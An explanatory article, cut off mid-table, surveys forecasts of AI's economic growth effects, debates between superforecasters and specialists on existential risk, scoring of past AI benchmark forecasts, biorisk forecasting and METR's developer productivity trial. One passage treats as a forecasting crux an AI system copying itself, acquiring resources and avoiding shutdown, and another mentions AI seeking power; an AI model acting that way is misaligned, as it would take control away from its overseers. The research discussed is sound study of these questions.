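Two people who disagree about future growth may disagree about how likely rapid progress is, about what it would do, or about both. A simple illustration shows how much each belief matters. Suppose that growth is 3.5% with rapid progress, which has a 14% chance, and 2.3% otherwise. (The 2.3% is an assumption for the example, not a survey answer.) Expected growth is then

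$$0.14 \times 3.5 + 0.86 \times 2.3 \approx 2.5\%.$$

Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% raises expected growth only to 2.6%. Keeping the chance at 14% but using the AI professionals' estimate of 5.3% growth under rapid progress raises it to 2.7%. Even if rapid progress were certain, expected growth would be only 3.5% if the economists are right about its effect. An economist with these beliefs could see new models, become much more confident in rapid progress and hardly change their growth forecast.

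### Splitting the disagreement in two

Karger and colleagues measured this by applying the law of total variance twice. They first separated the variation that remains once the scenario is known from the variation that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. They then divided each into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists, giving four parts.

| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2025–2029 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
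|---|---|---|
| Own doubt about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, and much less about whether it will arrive. For growth, disagreement about outcomes within a scenario was about fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario would happen. The pattern held for unemployment, household income and wealth. Each economist's own uncertainty was larger than either kind of disagreement.

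The researchers made several assumptions in this calculation. Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress, so the researchers treated slow and moderate progress as one case and inferred its distribution from the other two. They left out the answers of 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question, because the inferred distribution was mathematically impossible.

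Merging slow and moderate progress hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress anything from 17% to 60%, a much wider spread than for rapid progress. However, the median growth forecasts for the two cases were only 0.6 points apart (2.0% and 2.6%). If the probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of about 0.3, this hidden disagreement adds roughly

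$$0.6^2 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.03,$$

or 1.5% of the total variance of 2.2. That is five times the reported 0.3% but still only a tenth of the disagreement about outcomes.

A more serious problem is that the 16.1% includes disagreements unrelated to AI. Two economists who agree about AI may differ over immigration or trade policy, and the method counts this as disagreement about outcomes. The forecasts for slow progress give a rough idea of how much disagreement is of this kind, since AI matters least there. The middle half of economists expected growth between 1.5% and 2.2% with slow progress, and between 2.9% and 4.5% with rapid progress. The spread more than doubles, so economists clearly disagree about AI's effects too. But they thought rapid progress unlikely, so its wider spread contributes little to the total.

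The tiny share for disagreement about progress also depends on the economists' modest view of what AI would do. Disagreement over how likely a scenario is affects growth forecasts only if the scenario would change growth. If a group expected 20% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, a member who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would forecast 3.8% growth, and one who gave it a 30% chance would forecast 7.4%.

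### Cunningham's opposite view

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters broadly agreed on how quickly businesses adopt new technology and how well AI can replace human services, but disagreed about how capable AI would become.

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey answers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who assumed that AI could affect 20% of US tasks and that businesses would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Assuming average labour savings of 27% on each automated task, he estimated a total productivity gain of at most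 0.71% over the decade.

Near the high end of the forecasts, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, and their model produced economic growth of about 18% a year and an 85% fall in wages. The highest growth figure comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, though the model's lead author said he didn't expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

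These examples seem to support Cunningham, because a model in which AI does 4.6% of tasks and one in which it does all of them make very different assumptions about machines. But Acemoglu's 23% is a judgement about what is profitable, which is partly economics. The models also disagree when the amount of automation is the same. Cunningham notes that Epoch AI's model still gives growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Scaling Acemoglu's estimate up in proportion gives

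$$0.71\% \times \frac{40}{4.6} \approx 6.2\%$$

over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year. Acemoglu didn't design his method for such large changes, so this is only a rough comparison. Even so, the remaining gap is too large to come from views about AI alone. Epoch AI's model allows the gains to finance far more investment in computing, and Acemoglu's calculation has no such feedback.

Two results from the survey are also evidence against Cunningham's view. Economists and AI professionals gave almost the same probability of at least moderate progress, yet their growth forecasts under rapid progress differed by 1.8 points. LEAP panellists who answered similar questions in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than this survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

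But the survey probably missed the people Cunningham had in mind. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Amodei's claim that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year and quotes an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that raises the possibility of 30% or more. Under rapid progress, the AI professionals' median 90th-percentile growth forecast for 2045–2049 was 9.3%, so the typical respondent in even the most optimistic group saw less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching Amodei's range. A survey that includes few people with such views can't show why they disagree with economists.

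### Did everyone picture the same AI?

The study's conclusion holds only if respondents imagined roughly the same machines when they read "rapid progress". The scenario combines research, writing, programming and robotics, and respondents were told that progress might be uneven. One economist may have pictured excellent software but unreliable robots, while another pictured both working perfectly. If their growth forecasts differed for that reason, the calculation would classify a disagreement about AI as one about economics.

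Karger and colleagues accept that this could happen but think the effect was small. In the written explanations, respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that respondents pictured a similar mix of abilities. They may still have pictured different overall levels of ability, because "rapid" covers any AI that passes the threshold, however far beyond it goes.

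That difference could have a large effect on forecasts. In Korinek and Suh's model, different kinds of work depend on each other, so the tasks machines can't do hold back the rest. As a simplified example, suppose making a product takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over some of those hours at no cost. If AI takes over 50 hours, the same people can make twice as much. If it takes over 90, they can make ten times as much, and if it takes over 99, a hundred times as much. An economist who reads "most tasks" as 60% and an engineer who reads it as 99% would therefore give very different forecasts even if they agreed about the economics.

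The forecasts for 2050 are also weaker because the scenarios stop in 2030, so respondents had to guess how AI would develop over the next 20 years. For labour force participation, disagreement about outcomes made up 11.6% of the variation in forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Part of that increase may reflect different views about AI in the 2040s. The 2030 results are therefore the better test, and they still support Karger and colleagues.

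The survey's conclusion seems right for the economists it covered. The economists granted that AI would surpass people at most work and still forecast growth of 3.5%, so doubt about the technology alone can hardly explain their forecast. Cunningham may still be right about the dispute between economists and the most optimistic people in the AI industry, since the two sides could be picturing very different AI systems. To find out, researchers would have to give both sides a scenario that states exactly which tasks remain for people, and at what cost.

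### Similar forecasts but different policies

Karger and colleagues also described six policies, including how the government would pay for them, and asked whether it should adopt each one. For five of the policies, the table shows the share of respondents who supported each with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
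| Higher and longer unemployment benefits for displaced workers | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed government job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

The groups broadly agreed about help for people who lose their jobs to automation, but they split over much broader measures. The widest gap, 43 points, was over the job guarantee. Different expectations about the economy can't explain that gap, because the public's growth forecasts were close to the economists' and its employment forecasts were slightly more optimistic.

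Most economists (56.8%) opposed the job guarantee, even though they expected it to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies. Their median forecast was a rise of 1 point by 2030, or 2 points with rapid progress. Most supported higher unemployment benefits, which they expected to have no effect on growth or participation, and some described them as a way to keep society stable. Concerns about cost, fairness or how well a programme would run evidently mattered more to them than its expected effects on growth and participation.

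The economists' opposition to universal basic income fits their forecasts more closely. They expected it to lower participation by 2 points and leave growth unchanged, and many disliked the 15% sales tax that would pay for it. The survey's questions about support for each policy did not specify a rate of AI progress. Some economists wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, so their opposition may be to adopting it now. Several also doubted that retraining, the economists' favourite policy, could keep up with rapid AI progress.

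### What the best-known economists say

Only two well-known economists took part in the forecasting study, so the Clark Center's polls are an important source for the views of leading economists. The centre, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, runs panels of leading economists in the US and Europe, which together have more than 80 members, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. Panellists say whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. Karger and colleagues invited the whole US panel to take part in their long forecasting survey, but almost none of its members did.

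In 2025 the Clark Center asked its US and European panels whether AI would substantially increase growth in income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. *AI and Growth* reports that 4% of the US panel strongly agreed, 42% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel's answers were similar. Acemoglu, who sits on the US panel, said that the applications needed for substantial growth didn't exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

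Those percentages give more weight to confident answers, so they don't show the share of economists who gave each answer. If one economist agrees with a confidence of 9 out of 10 and two are uncertain with a confidence of 3 each, the published result is 60% agreement, although only one of the three agreed. An economist can also be highly confident that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and that "uncertain" answer then counts for more than a hesitant "agree".

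The panel's answers may be consistent with the forecasting study, even though 46% of the panel expected a substantial increase in growth and the study's median forecast was close to the recent rate. The centre defines "substantial" as large enough to make a difference that matters, and gives no number, so a panellist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth could reasonably call the increase substantial. The same panellist could forecast growth of 2.5%, if growth would have fallen to 2% without AI.

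The centre's most recent AI poll, in May 2026, was about jobs. The US panel was "rather unsure", according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, which compares today's fears with earlier predictions that automation would cause mass unemployment.

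## Debates between forecasters and specialists, and how their forecasts scored

Most people in the surveys described so far answered alone. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists argue with each other for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The institute wanted to know whether either side could persuade the other, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

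### How the tournament worked

Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. The specialists typically worked at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, and only about 30 of them worked on AI. (A summary by Hadshar and the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, but this must be a mistake, because it also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.)

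Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts about pandemics. The organisers then put them in online teams made up of either superforecasters or specialists, and later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists to debate. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, but each person kept their own forecast and teams did not have to agree.

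Because the institute couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Under this method, participants also predict what the other superforecasters and specialists will answer, and those who come closest score best. The institute gave further prizes for well-argued explanations. One drawback of reciprocal scoring is that it doesn't reward participants for being right about 2100.

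### What each side estimated

The table gives median estimates. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
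| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high, so the relative gap is larger in the near term. The superforecasters put the 2030 risk at one in a million, so they were evidently able to write very small numbers. The suspicion that people write "5%" when they mean "almost never" is therefore weaker here than it was for AI Impacts' survey.

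The AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, higher than even the 10% that LEAP's experts later gave assuming rapid AI progress. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, since about 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

The superforecasters didn't dismiss AI risk, despite their low estimates. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. But when the institute asked superforecasters after the tournament to divide $50 billion from scratch, they put nuclear weapons first. That fits their forecasts, since they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

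Most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do rather than when it would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank only from roughly ninefold to sixfold. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%.

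In both groups, participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the superforecasters' median. This is a reason to trust the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. But the top fifth of AI specialists was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they belong to a small circle that has spent a lot of time comparing forecasts. They were no better than the specialists at predicting specialists' forecasts.

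### Why the debate changed few minds

In their teams' written summaries, participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Those with high estimates answered that an AI would have many possible methods, such as biological weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They also thought people would hand over critical systems because it would be so efficient.

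Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is less likely to embarrass them when no result will show whether they were wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

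The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts also has a more innocent explanation. Two people can agree about the next two years and honestly disagree about the next eighty, because a small difference in how fast they expect AI to improve has a larger effect over time. The overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence for Karger and colleagues' account, though they could come from spending time with people who share one's views.

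Several participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled that feedback on a forecast usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. Among the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to make the specialists' case.

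One commenter suspected that personality played a part, though nobody tested this. Superforecasters already enter forecasting contests in their spare time, but spending several months on one is unusual for a biologist or an AI researcher. The specialists who agreed to take part and stayed may therefore be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

### A second attempt with 22 people

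The institute's next project dealt with several of these complaints. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and eleven specialists who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

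The concerned group's members came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, so the group doesn't represent AI specialists in general.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

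The debate caused little of that movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

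The two groups disagreed about the timing. When the institute asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected very capable AI this century, followed by centuries in which people stayed in charge. The institute's researchers say they don't fully understand why the sceptics expect such a long gap. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

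The groups also made different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, in which large mammals often died out when humans reached a new continent. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting anything.

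"Sceptic" may be a misleading label. One member of that group said they counted as a sceptic only because others gave far higher numbers, and another said that a 1% risk was high.

### Events that would change their minds

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that the answers could settle at least part of the dispute.

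One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar body, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding roughly a 1% chance but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without the ability they fear.

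Even so, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This follows from how probabilities work. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If $x$ is the sceptics' estimate in 2030 when METR has found nothing, then

$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99 \times x = 0.1\%,$$

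which makes $x$ about 0.09%. The sceptics would change their minds tenfold if the event occurred, but they were 99% sure that it wouldn't, and then their estimate would hardly move.

Beyond that question, the two groups wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Theoretical arguments for the danger had not persuaded the sceptics, but they would be persuaded by evidence of new lethal technologies, or of real AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

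Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. So a sceptic could be wrong about benchmark results for the next five years and still have little reason to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Another strong crux was whether the participants' peers would change their minds. Participants may defer to people they respect, or they may reason that those people would only change their minds if something surprising had happened.

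### A pilot on faster AI research

In 2025, METR and the institute ran a pilot study of a narrower disagreement. They asked 8 specialists and 10 superforecasters whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress, and how this would affect society.

The pilot defined the speed-up through "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in method. For example, a developer who doubles the computing power and switches to a method that needs half as much for the same result has four times the effective compute. Participants gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

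The specialists' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists answered 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Such a result would therefore remove most of the disagreement. High scores on a benchmark of day-long tasks would not have that effect, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

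The groups remained far apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the specialists' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap.

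Economists and AI professionals showed a milder form of the same pattern, agreeing about the chance of AI progress but disagreeing about growth. The same doubt applies, because the participants may have pictured different AI systems. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The pilot is tiny, and METR chose the specialists for technical experience in AI or experience in forecasting its progress. Only one of the specialists had a doctorate in computer science.

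### How the 2022 forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

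| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, the Brier scores of the specialists and the superforecasters are

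$$(0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84 \quad \text{and} \quad (0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95.$$

A forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, better than either group's. Both groups were badly wrong, and the superforecasters scored slightly worse. The Brier score understates the difference between them, since the specialists had given the result nearly four times as high a probability as the superforecasters had. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored better by only 0.007.

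Events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so one surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they weren't independent, since a general advance in language models would raise all four results together.

The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Their advantage on AI therefore wasn't simply a matter of knowing more about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million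 from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

But individual participants, expert or not, were less accurate than two simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, the institute found only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

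The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. People who forecast 2025 well were about as worried about AI by 2100 as people who forecast it badly. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but these results did not show that. The test was weak, however, because it had 38 questions, few of them about AI. Luck therefore accounts for much of each person's score, which makes any real correlation look smaller.

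More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

LEAP's members had seen three more years of AI progress when they started forecasting, but their early forecasts were also too low. Within weeks, a model scored 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, beating the experts' forecast for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert had not expected that score until the end of 2030.

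That was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so the new model added two to the total that AI could solve. Some forecasters had also expected much more, with a quarter of superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

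The FrontierMath forecasts that Murphy and colleagues collected in 2025 were more clearly wrong, since even the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 75%. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

In wave 8 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes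 short of the experts', with more than seven months left.

People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon for the year already looked clearly too cautious by early March.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a different group, which did better. Its 421 members made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran it. They were mostly early in their careers, half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad.

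| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
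| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The results are not evidence that the people most worried about AI are the best forecasters. This group predicted one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to predict almost three. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The group also misjudged how the world would respond, since revenue was nearly double its forecast and public concern was less than a third of what the group predicted. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure.

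### Biologists on what AI can do

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalist forecasters, how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median specialist put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

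Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that standard until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The specialists also thought safeguards could undo most of the added risk. They put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if the models also had built-in protections against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

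Forecasters made the opposite error when they predicted what people would achieve with AI's help. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that are part of building a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of the novices would finish all three tasks.

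| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Their median is imprecise because there were only 17 of them, but even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. In the actual results, about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. That is too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, though a 27% success rate would have meant about 20 successes.

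The same survey gives reason to doubt conditional forecasts. In the 2025 study, the median specialist had said that the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.5% once AI matched the top virologists. o3 had already matched them when Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. Yet the 77 forecasters, before they saw the trial's results, put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition. They were not the same people as the specialists, and some may not have heard about o3. But if forecasters react less to an event than their colleagues said they would, a conditional forecast is a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition is met.

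After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The respondents expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

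## What software engineers say about AI and what trials measured

The forecasters in the laboratory trial expected AI to help novices far more than it did, and experienced software engineers made a similar mistake about their own work in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 of them. The developers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

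### How the trial worked

The developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. Most had programmed professionally for over a decade, and they had worked on their project for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a paid code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but no generative AI.

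Earlier studies in real workplaces had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive. METR avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before the coin toss and then measuring the time each one took:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1.$$

A value of −0.20 means tasks took 20% less time with AI. The developers reported their own hours, usually while recording their screens, and the researchers used the earlier time estimates to adjust for each task's difficulty.

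METR also described the trial to specialists in economics and machine learning and offered them up to $50 for accurately predicting the result. Someone who predicted a 39% time saving would have earned about $18.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' prediction | −38% | 62 minutes |
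| Developers' prediction | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

METR's trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, which means the true effect could be close to zero, but a time saving of 20% or more is well outside that range.

### Why experience didn't correct the mistake

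After doing the work, the developers changed their average estimate by 4 percentage points, but it would have had to change by 43 to match the result. One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI in 119 minutes never finds out how long it would have taken her alone, so she can only compare her time with a guess.

AI may also make work feel faster by making it easier. In a 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, 48% of developers who regularly use AI said it reduced their mental effort, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). An hour of reading suggestions could easily feel shorter than an hour of hard thinking, though nobody has shown that this explains the error in METR's trial.

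The economists and machine-learning specialists did not have this misleading experience, but their estimates were even further off. They may have relied on published experiments. Becker and colleagues cite two that found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but both used coding exercises made up for research. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in a language model's training data.

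Developers can still reliably report other things, such as whether a suggestion worked or which jobs they no longer dread. But the trial gives a reason to distrust their confidence about how long their work would have taken without AI, because they can't observe that.

### What the slowdown applies to

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down programmers in general. They examined 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' inexperience with the tools (only 44% had used Cursor before). They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence on the other nine. The developers knew their code very well and had to meet high standards, so AI could help them less than it might have helped a beginner or someone starting a new project.

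The choice of tasks may also have hidden some of AI's benefit. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back work that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, because random assignment might have barred them from using it. They also left out large, open-ended jobs, where AI might have helped more. They could believe that the tools had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that newer models would, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

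### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) repeated the experiment in late 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
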